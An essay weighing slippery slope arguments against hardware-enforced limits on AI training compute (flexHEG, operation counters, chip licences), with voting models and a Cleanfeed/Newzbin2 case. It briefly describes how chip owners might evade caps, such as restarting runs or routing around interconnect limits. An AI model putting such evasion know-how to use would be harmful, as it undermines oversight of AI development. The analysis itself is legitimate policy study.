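# Slippery slope arguments against control infrastructure, and when they hold for limits on AI training compute

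## Slippery slope arguments and limits on AI training built into chips

People who make a slippery slope argument accept that a proposed measure may be harmless or even useful, but oppose it because they think adopting it would make a worse measure more likely. Such arguments are common in disputes over guns, abortion and free speech. People can make the same argument against newer proposals to have the chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems limit how much computing goes into any one system.

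A legislator considering such a proposal may think the limit reasonable, as it would stop only the very largest training runs, which few companies in the world can afford. But she may worry that once every advanced chip can halt a computation, a later government or agency will find it easier to halt computations that ought to go ahead.

The legal scholar Volokh (2002), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, starts from the same predicament, with gun registration as one of the tolerable-looking measures and a total gun ban as the feared result. Volokh deliberately defines a slippery slope broadly, as any case where a first decision, A, which may look attractive in its own right, has the effect of "materially increasing the probability that others will bring about" a later decision, B, that the person judging A opposes. A need not entail B or be a milder version of it, just as registering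 guns is not a milder form of confiscating them. Because the definition refers to "others", a legislator who is certain she would never vote for B may still have to consider whether A makes other people more likely to bring it about. The definition also depends on who is judging A, since anyone who would welcome B will count the same rise in probability in A's favour.

Function creep, the use of a system for purposes other than the one it was built for, only partly overlaps with the slippery slope. If a government lowers a cap on training tenfold for the same safety reasons it gave for the original cap, people who object to the lower cap face a slippery slope but not function creep, because the purpose hasn't changed. If grid planners start to consult chip-location records that a government collected to catch smugglers, that is function creep but probably not a slippery slope, because nobody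 is likely to object.

A third sort of complaint is that the control is bad in itself. Tamper sensors might raise false alarms and interrupt a run across thousands of chips, or data sent off the chip might leak trade secrets. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses both problems. Chip owners would face them even if no government changed the rules again, so a legislator can weigh them without predicting what governments will do later.

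### Training compute and the case for a cap

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its weights, until the model performs well on some body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of numbers that may have a fractional part. The totals are hard to picture. At a steady 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy a single chip for about 3,000 years and 100,000 chips for about twelve days. (Real runs fall short of full speed and take longer.)

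Regulators care about training compute because it roughly tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found that performance improves predictably with compute, data and model size, and developers have responded by scaling up. O'Gara and colleagues estimate that the largest training runs grew more than fourfold a year over the last decade. Compute is also easier to control than algorithms or datasets, which anyone can copy, because chips are physical objects that only a handful of firms produce. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023.

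Governments have already used compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until another order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such rules rely on figures supplied by the developers themselves, and that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them.

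A compute cap, a limit on training compute that the hardware itself enforces, goes further than a reporting rule. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the main argument for one. If states come to see an acute danger of AI systems escaping human control, they may want to promise one another that, for a time, nobody will train anything more capable than what already exists. A ceiling on training compute is the simplest way to quantify that promise, and rivals who do not trust each other to keep it might trust a limit built into each other's chips.

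### Three designs

No single chip can train a leading model, so developers spread the work over many thousands of chips, which continually exchange intermediate results over very fast links. An interconnect limit caps how many chips can be connected by these links. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In one, the "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorises each to communicate at full speed only with the others in it. Traffic leaving the pod passes through a much slower channel, and the chips shut down if they detect an unauthorised neighbour or altered firmware (the low-level code that runs a device). According to Ansari, one proposal that grew out of a US government consultation would allow less than 1 gigabyte a second outside the pod, compared with the 900 gigabytes a second that an H100's fast links carry.

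Under the "adjustable cap", each chip has a cryptographic identity, verifies the identity of any chip it exchanges data with, and accepts only a set number of partners. A regulator, or whoever else has the authority, can change that number by sending a signed instruction. The chips check the number periodically and, if it has fallen, cut links that were previously allowed.

Either version limits the size of a cluster but limits total operations only indirectly, since a small pod can pass any threshold if it runs long enough. Owners can also get around the limit by routing traffic through the ordinary processors in each server, at some loss of speed, or by training over ordinary internet connections, which Ansari reports start-ups have done across continents for models of up to 10 billion weights.

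An operation counter goes after the total directly. The difficulty is that no chip sees the whole run, so each must learn from the others how much work lies behind the data it receives. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a log that travels with the data. Each chip gets a gatekeeper on its data connection. At the start, an operator switches the chip off and on again to clear its memory, and the gatekeeper generates a fresh identity number and sets its own count to zero. From then on it tallies the operations its chip performs. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the gatekeeper attaches its entire log, which lists every chip that has contributed so far and the operations credited to each. The gatekeeper at the other end merges the two logs by a simple rule:

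- entry for each contributor = the larger of the figure already held and the figure received;
- compute behind the data = the sum of all entries.

The log keeps a separate entry for each chip to prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and passes it back. With a single running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The merged log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a cluster of a million chips, the whole log takes up about 30 megabytes, which is very small compared with the data such chips already exchange.

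A finished model leaves the cluster with a signed certificate of the log. Petrie and colleagues call such records receipts, and point out that the processors can condense them into a statement, such as that training the model took fewer than a given number of operations, without disclosing anything else about how the developer built it. To enforce a cap, the gatekeeper blocks any operation that would take the total over the threshold.

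The obvious way to cheat is to stop training just short of the limit, export the half-trained model, and load it back in as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne propose accepting large inputs only after an auditor has vouched for them or a long delay has passed. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, a developer would need ten restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 FLOP this way.

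An operating licence brings a human authority back into the decision. The chip will not perform large runs (or, in stricter versions, any work at all) without a current licence that the authority has signed with a secret key. The manufacturer stores the matching public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, and the chip uses it to check that each licence is genuine. In the scheme that O'Gara and colleagues set out, each licence names one device, so owners cannot share it, and has a higher serial number than the last, so they cannot use it twice. A meter on the chip, most likely one that counts clock cycles, tracks how much of the licence's allowance remains. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows; in one scheme that Ansari cites, from the research organisation RAND, it drops to 1 per cent of normal performance. Intel On Demand is a similar commercial scheme, under which customers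 buy licences to unlock features of processors they already own.

The licence is enforceable because it expires. An owner controls which signals reach the chip and could block an order to stop, so, as Petrie and colleagues note, the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to make its permission to run lapse unless someone renews it. The licence also differs politically from the counter, which applies one threshold to everybody, because a licensing authority can approve one company and refuse another for reasons that no chip could measure.

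### FlexHEG, and two choices any designer faces

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposed platform that could run any of these caps. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory, and a second, general-purpose processor called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip must pass through the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a detection system wipes the secret keys the device uses to sign its claims. The system can optionally also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

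The firmware on the guarantee processor expires. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the device might have to install an update about every three months, or the guarantee processor would block the chip. An update can also shorten or lengthen this interval. Updates bring security patches, and they can bring new rules. The processor accepts an update only if it carries enough signatures from approvers, the parties whose consent a rule change needs. Approvers could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Designers have also considered ways to make some changes impossible even for the approvers. This adaptability is intentional. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, lists "maximum flexibility" for decision-makers, with no need to alter the hardware, as one of its two critical requirements.

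A chip can be designed to prove how it was used without being able to block any use. Its owner could show that no model trained on it had exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and courts, inspectors or rival states would decide how to respond to an owner who broke that limit. Petrie and colleagues argue that flexHEGs "configured for verification only" would give states no coercive power they do not already have. That seems fair about the chips themselves, although a state can compel an owner to hand over the proof.

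A flexHEG device configured only for verification, with no blocking rules in its firmware, may be one update away from having them. The same is not true of hardware that has no means of stopping the chip, and the two can differ physically. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, whereas binding guarantees about future use require an enclosure that can disable the chip. Only hardware that cannot stop the chip is verification-only in a sense that should reassure a worried legislator. Petrie and colleagues come closer to such a design when they suggest, for privacy reasons, that verification should come without any mechanism for forced updates.

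The other choice is between fixed and updatable limits. A fixed pod always keeps the limit it was built with, so a government that wants a tighter one must wait for new chips to replace the old. An updatable design lets the government change chips already running in data centres. Engineers have good reasons to prefer updates, since security holes need patching, chips in a pod break and need replacing, and nobody knows what threshold will make sense in five years. But a government could use the same update mechanism to impose a stricter limit.

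### How far off the hardware is

No chip on sale enforces a compute cap. In April 2026, Ansari rated the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms and judged that on-chip operation counting, hardware off-switches and hardware-enforced licensing still require research and development. Ansari also noted that on-chip mechanisms had no working prototypes, and rated networking limits inside the chip as speculative, though external limits on cluster size could come sooner. Location checks are further along. The Chip Security Act, which would require them, was under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

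Building limits into chips is estimated to take years. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to get flexHEG components into all the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop mattering for the most advanced training. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work.

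Petrie and Aarne think modified firmware could bring licensing to some existing chips by making them require periodic authorisation, although an attacker with physical access might defeat it by disturbing the voltage as the chip checks a signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more robust version for future chips, with thousands of small security blocks, each checking separately for a valid licence. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 such blocks would use less than 1 per cent of the transistors on an H100. Design cycles and the stock of chips already sold would still delay adoption.

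### Four later steps

CNAS mentions as an advantage of its proposal that these mechanisms "need not be used immediately" after governments mandate them. A critic will see a risk in this, because an unused capacity in every advanced chip is available to whoever governs next. The critic should say what a later government might do with it. There are at least four possibilities, and a design that is vulnerable to one may be fairly safe from another.

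The simplest way to tighten the limit is to lower the cap, leaving the hardware, the chips covered and the stated purpose unchanged. At the speeds given earlier, a cap of 10^26 FLOP affects people who can run 100,000 chips for twelve days, while a cap of 10^24 affects those who can run 1,000 for that long, who may well include universities and mid-sized companies. People may push for a lower cap in good faith. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls once somebody has demonstrated it, as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, giving more actors reason to acquire it. A fixed cap will therefore hold back less each year.

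A government could instead keep the same number and cover more chips. Current proposals target data-centre hardware. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think an international agreement could probably exempt consumer graphics chips, but they also want the parties to monitor and renegotiate the line between chips that matter for AI and those that do not. CNAS already accepts that limited mechanisms on consumer graphics chips may be useful if those chips come under export control.

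Critics who worry about new kinds of rule don't need to speculate about what is technically possible, because Petrie and colleagues list the possibilities as features. A flexHEG device might stop working outside an approved area, limit the data that goes into a model, halt training when the model fails a test, or run a powerful model only on approved machines with particular safeguards. An authority could also refuse a licence to one named user. People who favour a cap would welcome some of these rules, especially a compulsory safety test, so a new rule is not automatically harmful. Rules about content also face a technical obstacle, because the device can separate permitted from forbidden uses only where the computation differs, and a search for software flaws looks the same whether the searcher means to repair them or exploit them.

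The last possibility is that the controls are used for a new purpose, which is function creep in the strict sense and may not require any change to the rules. A state that controls licences for chips abroad could renew them promptly for countries that sign a trade agreement and slowly for countries that do not. A government could also delay renewals for a domestic company that had displeased it. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, and a political one, because many states will not accept the leverage that concentrated authority gives its holder. Petrie and colleagues concede that a comprehensive regime for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse", and propose to reduce that potential by requiring several major states to approve every rule. This offers some protection against bad rules, but less against licences being refused for bad reasons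 under good rules, unless the states must also agree on the licences.

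## What a slippery slope argument has to show

A legislator who fears one of these later steps still has to decide whether that fear justifies giving up the first step. Volokh divides this decision into three questions: how much she likes the first step, how much she dislikes the later one, and how likely the first is to lead others to bring about the later one. If she can give rough numerical answers, she can combine them into a test.

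Suppose she votes for a cap and it passes. She gets its net benefit, meaning all its effects except its influence on the later step, and she runs whatever risk of the later step then exists. If the cap fails she loses the benefit but doesn't escape the risk, because a government may take the later step anyway. Comparing the two outcomes, and writing P for probability, the slippery slope argument succeeds when

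[P(later step given first step) − P(later step without it)] × harm of the later step > net benefit of the first step

Suppose she values the cap at 5, puts the harm of the later step at 100, and thinks the later step has a 0.30 chance of happening once the cap exists. If the chance without the cap is 0.10, the cap adds 0.20 to the risk, the expected harm from the cap is 20, and she should vote against it. If the chance without the cap is 0.27, the cap adds only 0.03, the expected harm is 3, and she should vote for it. The two cases differ only in how likely the later step would be without the cap, and the counterfactual test is to ask how likely that is. With these values, the argument succeeds only if the cap raises the risk by more than five percentage points.

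Each of the four later steps described above can add to the expected harm. If a cap raised the chance of each by two percentage points, and each would do harm of 100, the total expected harm would be 8, which outweighs the benefit even though the expected harm from any single step would not.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, but people who disagree about a cap can use the formula to find out whether they disagree about its benefit, how bad the later step would be, or what governments would do without the cap.

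### Long chains and parallel routes

Many slippery slope arguments have several steps. *Label Over Logic?*, a 2026 study of how people and language models judge fallacies, uses a definition in which each added step makes the outcome less likely. Its example is a parent who keeps a child locked in a closet, reasoning that a child let out will roam the house, then the neighbourhood, and end up with traffickers.

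This complaint relies on multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. Suppose a government lowers a cap, a successor extends it to consumer chips, and an agency then uses it to punish a critic. If each step has a 0.5 chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 0.125. If each has a 0.3 chance, it is 0.027. With a harm of at most 100 at the end, the expected harm by this route is then at most 2.7, too little to outweigh a benefit of 5.

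When the chances of the steps are multiplied, each must be the chance of that step given that the earlier ones have happened. A government that has already lowered the cap and widened its coverage may be more willing than most to take the last step. Several routes may also lead to the same end. Volokh lists six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation. Six independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each would give a combined chance of about 26 per cent. But Volokh considers only two of the six fairly plausible, and two such routes would give just under 10 per cent. A critic of caps who lists many mechanisms therefore has to say which of them are likely to operate.

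### Who draws the line later

The standard objection is that people can accept the first step now and refuse the later one when it comes up. Volokh, citing a secondary source, credits the English jurist Maitland with a jibe at those who reject a sound decision "for fear of having to draw a sound distinction tomorrow". The legal scholar Rick Hills, whom Volokh quotes in the blog post *A Misconception About Slippery Slope Arguments*, answers slippery slope arguments with the idea of a "conceptual ledge", a place where a mind can stop, and says a mind that looks for such places will find plenty.

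Volokh replies that the objection involves "a different 'we'", because the people who vote on a cap of 10^26 FLOP may not be the people who later vote on a cap of 10^24. *Same-Sex Marriage and Slippery Slopes* (Volokh 2005) adds that the argument is useful only to someone who sees a difference between the two steps, since anyone who thinks them equally good or equally bad doesn't need it.

In *Paternalist Slopes*, the economists Whitman and Rizzo (2007) find the same ambiguity in the word "we", and borrow the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between reasonable and effective lines. A line is reasonable if someone can give a sensible argument for it, and effective if people will uphold it. People sometimes abandon reasonable lines and uphold arbitrary ones. Critics of slippery slope arguments tend to show that a reasonable line exists, but the legislator needs an effective one.

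With flexHEG, designers would have to specify who the "others" are. Petrie and Aarne would let different kinds of update require consent from different parties, and an update could change the rules for accepting later updates. The parties who approve the second threshold might therefore not be the ones who agreed to the first. Some people already want more than a cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) envisages flexHEGs as a foundation for limits on dataset size and checks on model architecture and licensing, as well as limits on operations. They may be right, but a legislator who wants only the cap should count them among those who may outvote her.

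### A case with no slope

It doesn't follow that others *will* draw the line somewhere else. Suppose 30 per cent of voters most want no cap, 40 per cent a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and 30 per cent a stricter cap of 10^24 FLOP. Suppose also that those at either end prefer the 10^26 cap to the opposite extreme. These preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has one favourite position and likes the others less the further they are from it.

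The moderate cap passes 70 to 30, with the votes of the moderates and the strict group. When someone proposes the stricter cap, the moderates join those who wanted no cap and defeat it 70 to 30. A proposal to repeal the moderate cap fails by the same margin. Volokh, who uses this split for a proposal about street cameras, concludes that as long as attitudes stay fixed, the moderates can vote for what they want without fear of a slippery slope.

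In some electorates of this kind, the first step even prevents the later one. Suppose voters must choose between the strict cap and no cap. If 25 of the 40 moderates prefer the strict cap, it wins 55 to 45. But once the moderate cap is in force, the strict cap loses 70 to 30.

To argue for a slope, a critic has to say which of these assumptions fails. The first step might change people's attitudes, or voters might be too busy to notice it. Some people might prefer either extreme to the compromise, for instance because they don't want to pay for a control but would want to use it fully once they had paid. Volokh thinks real voters commonly depart from the simple model in these ways, though he accepts that it is often a sensible first approximation. The moderates also need a vote on the next step. If an agency can change the threshold or refuse a licence by itself, a 40 per cent bloc in the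 middle of the electorate may not be able to stop it.

### Are such arguments fallacies?

Whitman and Rizzo, citing the legal scholar Eric Lode, report that many introductory logic textbooks have classed the slippery slope as a fallacy. Whether the label fits depends on the type of argument. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a survey by the philosopher Anneli Jefferson, distinguishes logical versions, in which accepting the first step commits a person to accepting the later one, from empirical versions, which predict what will happen.

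One logical version relies on vagueness. If a cap of 10^26 FLOP is acceptable, the argument goes, so is a slightly lower one, and repeating that step leads to accepting a cap low enough to stop a student's homework. Philosophers call this pattern a sorites, after the Greek for "heap", because the same reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap. Jefferson finds wide agreement that it is invalid. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is somewhat arbitrary, since 28 or 32 might save as many lives, but it is still different from a limit of 90.

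An empirical version is a forecast, so it has to be judged on its evidence and can't be dismissed for its form. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer made this point in a 1985 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, according to a passage by the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman that the blog The Incidental Economist reproduces. Koppelman gives the example of the US government's power to tax, which would in theory let it take all of everyone's income, though nobody expects it to. Volokh quotes Schauer as saying that exaggerated claims have made it possible for "the cognoscenti to sneer at all slippery slope arguments". Some of those claims came from courts. In 1872 the Tennessee Supreme Court refused to recognise an interracial marriage from another state, warning that it would otherwise have to accept incest and harems. Volokh notes that American law has since distinguished interracial marriage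 from both.

Koppelman's example weakens one common argument against flexHEG, which is that the hardware could enforce a long list of rules. Critics who make this argument still need to give a reason to think that having the hardware makes a government more likely to enforce those rules.

Whitman and Rizzo report that Lode thinks courts are more prone to slide than legislatures, because judges reason by analogy from earlier cases and try to avoid arbitrary lines, while a legislature can simply pick a number. Whitman and Rizzo mostly agree, but note that legislators sometimes write vague laws on purpose, to avoid settling a disagreement, and leave judges and agencies to interpret them. A compute cap would probably contain both precise and vague language. The figure of 10^26 is precise, but an agency could stretch a phrase such as "chips that matter for AI" without any vote on the threshold.

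In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman (2003) consider three objections to slippery slope arguments, all drawn from rational choice theory. They think none of the three always holds.

They call the first the automaton objection, because on this view the argument treats future decision-makers as machines that cannot refuse a bad proposal. This is the line-drawing objection again, and it has the same answer. The imputation objection is that if a measure leads to harm, a rational person would already have counted that harm against it, so it should never have looked attractive. That is true of someone who has already weighed the harm, but a slippery slope argument is a way of getting people to weigh it. Volokh gives a similar reply to those who want each proposal judged "on its own merits". Anyone who supported a return to Prohibition but refused to consider the black market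 would look short-sighted, he argues, and the reactions of later voters are consequences too.

The presentism objection is more troublesome. The people who take the later step will presumably think it right, so it is unclear why today's opinion should outrank theirs. Jefferson reports a stronger version from the philosopher Thomas Douglas, who treats future generations' approval as some evidence that the later step is acceptable. On this view, the more likely a slide is, the less likely it is to be bad. Jefferson answers that this misses the most common fear, that people whose values already differ from one's own will get their way.

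Both can be right about chips, but for different later steps. A government that lowers a cap in ten years may have learned what models trained with 10^24 FLOP can do, so its judgement should carry some weight now. The same reason doesn't apply when a government delays a company's licence because the company criticised it, since that decision isn't based on anything learned about AI.

In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001), the philosopher David Enoch makes a slippery slope argument against using slippery slope arguments. He holds that they depend on people being imperfect at drawing distinctions and sticking to them. But people will also be imperfect at drawing and sticking to the distinction between good and bad slippery slope arguments. If they accept the good ones, they will end up accepting bad ones too, so Enoch concludes that it would be better to use none.

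Enoch's conclusion is itself a forecast, so it has to meet the same test. It needs evidence that accepting sound slippery slope arguments makes people materially more likely to fall for unsound ones, and that the resulting mistakes do more harm than the sound arguments prevent. It also applies only to slopes that depend on blurred distinctions. Volokh's registration example doesn't depend on them, because a list of gun owners makes confiscation easier to carry out even if nobody's opinion of confiscation has changed. A critic of caps could accept all of Enoch's argument and still worry that caps would make further controls easier to carry out.

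Enoch's advice is perhaps best read as a rule of thumb for people who can't estimate the probabilities. Volokh suggests an opposite rule for certain fields, a rebuttable presumption against even small restrictions unless their benefits are very large. Which rule is better depends on whether it is worse to wrongly reject a restriction or to wrongly accept one, and much of the disagreement between the two sides on AI is about that question.

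### Would governments act anyway?

Aarne and Petrie's defense of flexHEG amounts to a claim about the second probability in the formula. They think governments are unlikely to adopt anything like it unless they become convinced that some AI may be as dangerous as nuclear technology, and that governments convinced of this would "likely seek to implement some form of oversight regardless". They note that the United States already controls and monitors chip exports heavily. FlexHEG could make such oversight more private, more transparent and less dependent on a single state. If they are right, the legislator's position is closer to the example with 0.27 than to the one with 0.10.

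One problem is that "some form of oversight" covers far more than the later steps critics fear. It includes both a duty to report large training runs and a power to switch off a named company's chips. A frightened government would surely impose the reporting duty, but that is little evidence that it could or would use the power to switch off chips. Export controls are good evidence that governments will restrict chip *sales* without needing any special hardware, but weaker evidence about chips that a buyer already has.

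Chips stay in use for years, and the alarm that led a government to demand control hardware in them may fade sooner. A later government might never have built such a system but could still find uses for it. Some of the hardware may also be in place before any alarm. Aarne and Petrie expect that chipmakers' existing security features, developed mostly for commercial purposes, may already serve some kinds of AI governance by the time states want an international agreement.

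Their claim would be supported by cases in which a government wanted to take a particular later step, had no hardware for it, and took it by other means, accepting the drawbacks. For a large data centre on a government's own territory, the claim is plausible even without such cases, because the site is hard to hide and officials can order the operator to stop a run or have the electricity cut off. A cap in the chips would add little to those powers. The seller's government has no comparable control over chips already sold abroad, so a licence that lapses unless that government renews it would add a great deal. A cap can therefore pass the counterfactual test for control of domestic data centres and fail it for control of exported chips.

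The fact that one control followed another doesn't show that the first helped to cause the second, because something else may have caused both. *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, a 2006 paper by the political theorist Andrew Lister, raises this problem about the gradual liberalisation of American laws on sexuality, where each reform could have been an independent result of changing conditions. Lister adds that those responsible for later reforms often cited the earlier ones, which is some sign of real influence. For caps on training compute, the obvious common cause is fear of AI. If fear produces first a cap and then a stricter one, voting down the first may not prevent the second. If officials defended the stricter cap on the ground that the hardware was already in place, that would be stronger evidence that the first cap helped to cause it.

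A control that stayed narrow is also ambiguous evidence, because the warning that it would expand may have been unfounded or may have helped keep it narrow. Rizzo and Whitman distinguish the slippery slope argument from the slippery slope event, and point out that people who believe the argument may act to prevent the event.

### The risk of refusing

The difference in the formula can also be negative. Volokh notes that refusing the first step may bring on the later one, for instance if voters turn against opponents they see as obstinate. David Schraub's *Sticky Slopes* (2013) describes a related effect, in which a movement's victory blocks its further goals. A narrow cap could block broader limits in this way if it let officials tell an anxious public that they had already acted.

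Defenders of a cap can make their own slippery slope argument from this. They can argue that if legislators reject a narrow control and a serious AI incident follows, a government with no precise tool will use a crude one, such as closing data centres or banning the sale of advanced chips. Petrie and Aarne expect that getting flexHEG into use would take years, which makes this argument more credible, since nobody could improvise flexHEG after the incident. If the cap lowered the chance of the crude measure from 0.30 to 0.20, it would avert an expected harm of 10, on top of its benefit of 5.

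But this is a forecast too, and it leaves out what a government might do after an incident if it already had the cap. Suppose the cap cuts the chance of an incident from 0.40 to 0.30, and that after an incident a government without capped chips would impose drastic restrictions half the time, while one that could tighten the limit by an update would do so 80 per cent of the time. The overall chance of drastic restrictions is then 0.20 without the cap and 0.24 with it, so the cap makes overreaction more likely even though it makes incidents rarer. With the harm set at 100, the cap adds an expected harm of 4, so on these invented figures the legislator should still, narrowly, vote for it. Closing data centres would be more disruptive than lowering a threshold, but it would also be more conspicuous, and a government might find it harder to keep up for long.

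### Losing a good first step

If enough voters fear the later step, the electorate may reject a first step that most voters think is good. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. In the electorate described earlier, 70 per cent prefer the moderate cap to none. If 21 of the 40 moderates vote against it because they fear it will lead to the strict cap, it fails by 51 to 49.

Voters who reject a moderate cap because they fear it will lead to a strict one may be exaggerating the danger, in which case they give up a benefit to avoid a small risk. If their fear is accurate, they vote correctly but still don't get what they most want, a moderate cap with no danger of the strict one.

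The remedy in either case is a safeguard that makes the later step less likely and that worried voters believe will work. In the first worked example, the cap raised the chance of the later step from 0.10 to 0.30. A safeguard that limited the chance to 0.14 would reduce the expected harm from 20 to 4, and the legislator could change her vote.

Volokh's main candidate is a constitutional right. If courts firmly protected a right to own guns, people who fear confiscation might be more willing to vote for registration, so a limit on government power may make modest regulation easier to pass. Rights to equal treatment can instead make the later step more likely, because a court may decide that a legislature that has taken the first step must, in fairness, take the later one. In a 2022 post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh also recommends bargains in which each side wins and loses something,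 so that neither gains political momentum.

Supporters of a cap therefore have their own reasons to want a firm bar on stricter caps. Those who would welcome a stricter cap later face a harder choice, because the bar that would win over the moderates would also make a stricter cap harder to adopt.

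## When the first control makes the next one cheaper

Police who set out to confiscate guns without knowing who owned them would have to search every home, rely on informers, or accept that many people would ignore the law. Volokh notes that the searches would be expensive and would also annoy people who own no guns and might otherwise support a ban. If owners have registered their guns, the police only need to visit the addresses on the list. Some voters who thought confiscation was more trouble than it was worth may then support it, even though they think no worse of guns than before. Volokh calls this a cost-lowering slippery slope. Registration came before confiscation in England, New York City and Australia. He thinks registration probably made confiscation easier there, and so more likely, but accepts that nobody can be sure it helped to cause it.

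### Cameras on street lamps

Volokh illustrates this with a hypothetical vote on whether a city should put video cameras on its street lamps. Police would erase the tapes every 24 hours and would not use face-recognition software, so the cameras would help solve street crimes but would be little use for tracking the government's enemies. Some residents like this plan but fear that the city will later archive the tapes and add face recognition.

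If cost did not matter, 20 per cent of voters would want no cameras, 20 per cent would want plain cameras and nothing more, and 60 per cent would want face recognition but would settle for plain cameras. However, 30 per cent of the people who like cameras, of either kind, think they cost too much. The votes then go as follows:

- Face recognition from the start gets 70 per cent of 60, or 42 per cent, and fails.
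- Plain cameras get 70 per cent of 80, or 56 per cent, and pass.
- Face recognition gets 60 per cent and passes once the cameras are up, because adding it costs nothing more.

Nobody's values changed between the votes. The 18 per cent who made the difference always liked face recognition and objected only to the price, which the city has now paid. Their preferences are multi-peaked, meaning that they prefer either extreme to the compromise. The losers are the 14 per cent who voted for plain cameras but didn't want face recognition. If they had voted no, plain cameras would have got only 42 per cent, and the city would have had neither the cameras nor the software.

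The result depends on the numbers. Let s be the share of voters who want the later step if cost is no object, m the share who want only the first step, and c the fraction of both groups who object to the cost. Under simple majority voting, the slope needs three conditions:

- s(1 − c) < 1/2, so that the later step fails if someone proposes it directly;
- (s + m)(1 − c) > 1/2, so that the first step passes;
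- s > 1/2, so that the later step passes once the cost has gone.

In Volokh's example, s is 0.6, m is 0.2 and c is 0.3. If only 45 per cent of voters wanted face recognition in principle, it would lose the vote both before and after the city bought cameras, no matter how cheap face recognition became.

The example also assumes that the upgrade is free. If more than one in six supporters of face recognition turned against it because of the price, it would get less than half the vote and fail. Volokh mentions that the moderates might therefore be able to prevent it by having the city install cameras that would be very expensive to convert.

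### Information, tools, experience and legal power

A first step can provide more than equipment. Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a proposal would give the government, and what other measures each would make cheaper. For example, a gun register provides information, and street cameras are tools.

He illustrates the role of experience with a small school choice programme, open only to children who would otherwise attend the worst state schools. Officials running it learn which private schools to admit and how to supervise them. Voters who opposed a general programme because they expected the government to bungle it may then change their minds. This works only if the small programme goes reasonably well, since a failure would make them more sceptical.

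A control can create new legal power as a side effect. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the police from searching every house in a town for guns. But a magistrate might find that an entry in a gun register gives probable cause to search the registered owner's home. Volokh doesn't think this is certain, because the owner may have lost the gun or keep it elsewhere.

A compute cap could make later controls easier to impose. Its logs would record who runs very large computations, its hardware could enforce other rules, officials would learn how to run the system, and a record of a forbidden training run might support a search warrant.

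Petrie and colleagues rely partly on this in their sketch of how flexHEG might be adopted. Companies and governments first adopt tamper-protected hardware to prevent model theft and comply with export controls. These early installations expose flaws and build trust, and governments begin to require the hardware for certain uses. Later, perhaps after an alarming incident, states extend it to far more data centres under an international agreement. Because each stage makes the next easier, people who hope for such an agreement will see the early stages as sensible preparation, while people who fear it have a reason to be wary of the first stage.

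### Cleanfeed, Newzbin2 and Cartier

The British internet provider BT ran a filter called Cleanfeed, which blocked websites carrying images of child abuse. In 2011 six film studios asked the High Court to make BT block Newzbin2, a site whose operators and users were infringing their copyright. SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reports that Mr Justice Arnold ruled for the studios that July. BT had to block the site's internet addresses and filter requests for its pages. According to the security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, under the terms of the order BT would use Cleanfeed to comply. Pinsent Masons' *BT given 14 days to block access to Newzbin2* quotes the final order, issued that October, which applied to customers whose connections already ran through Cleanfeed.

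Blocking Newzbin2 with BT's existing filter was cheap. BT put the initial cost at about £5,000, with £100 for each later notification, according to ISPreview's *Court gives UK ISP BT 14 days to block the Newzbin2 piracy* (2011). Arnold called the cost "modest and proportionate" and left BT to pay it because BT profited from the service that the infringers used. The law firm Wiggin, which later acted for trade mark owners against BT, cites a finding by Arnold that BT had spent a seven-figure sum on its original blocking system. BT's estimate of the initial cost of blocking Newzbin2 was therefore at most about 0.5% of what it had already spent.

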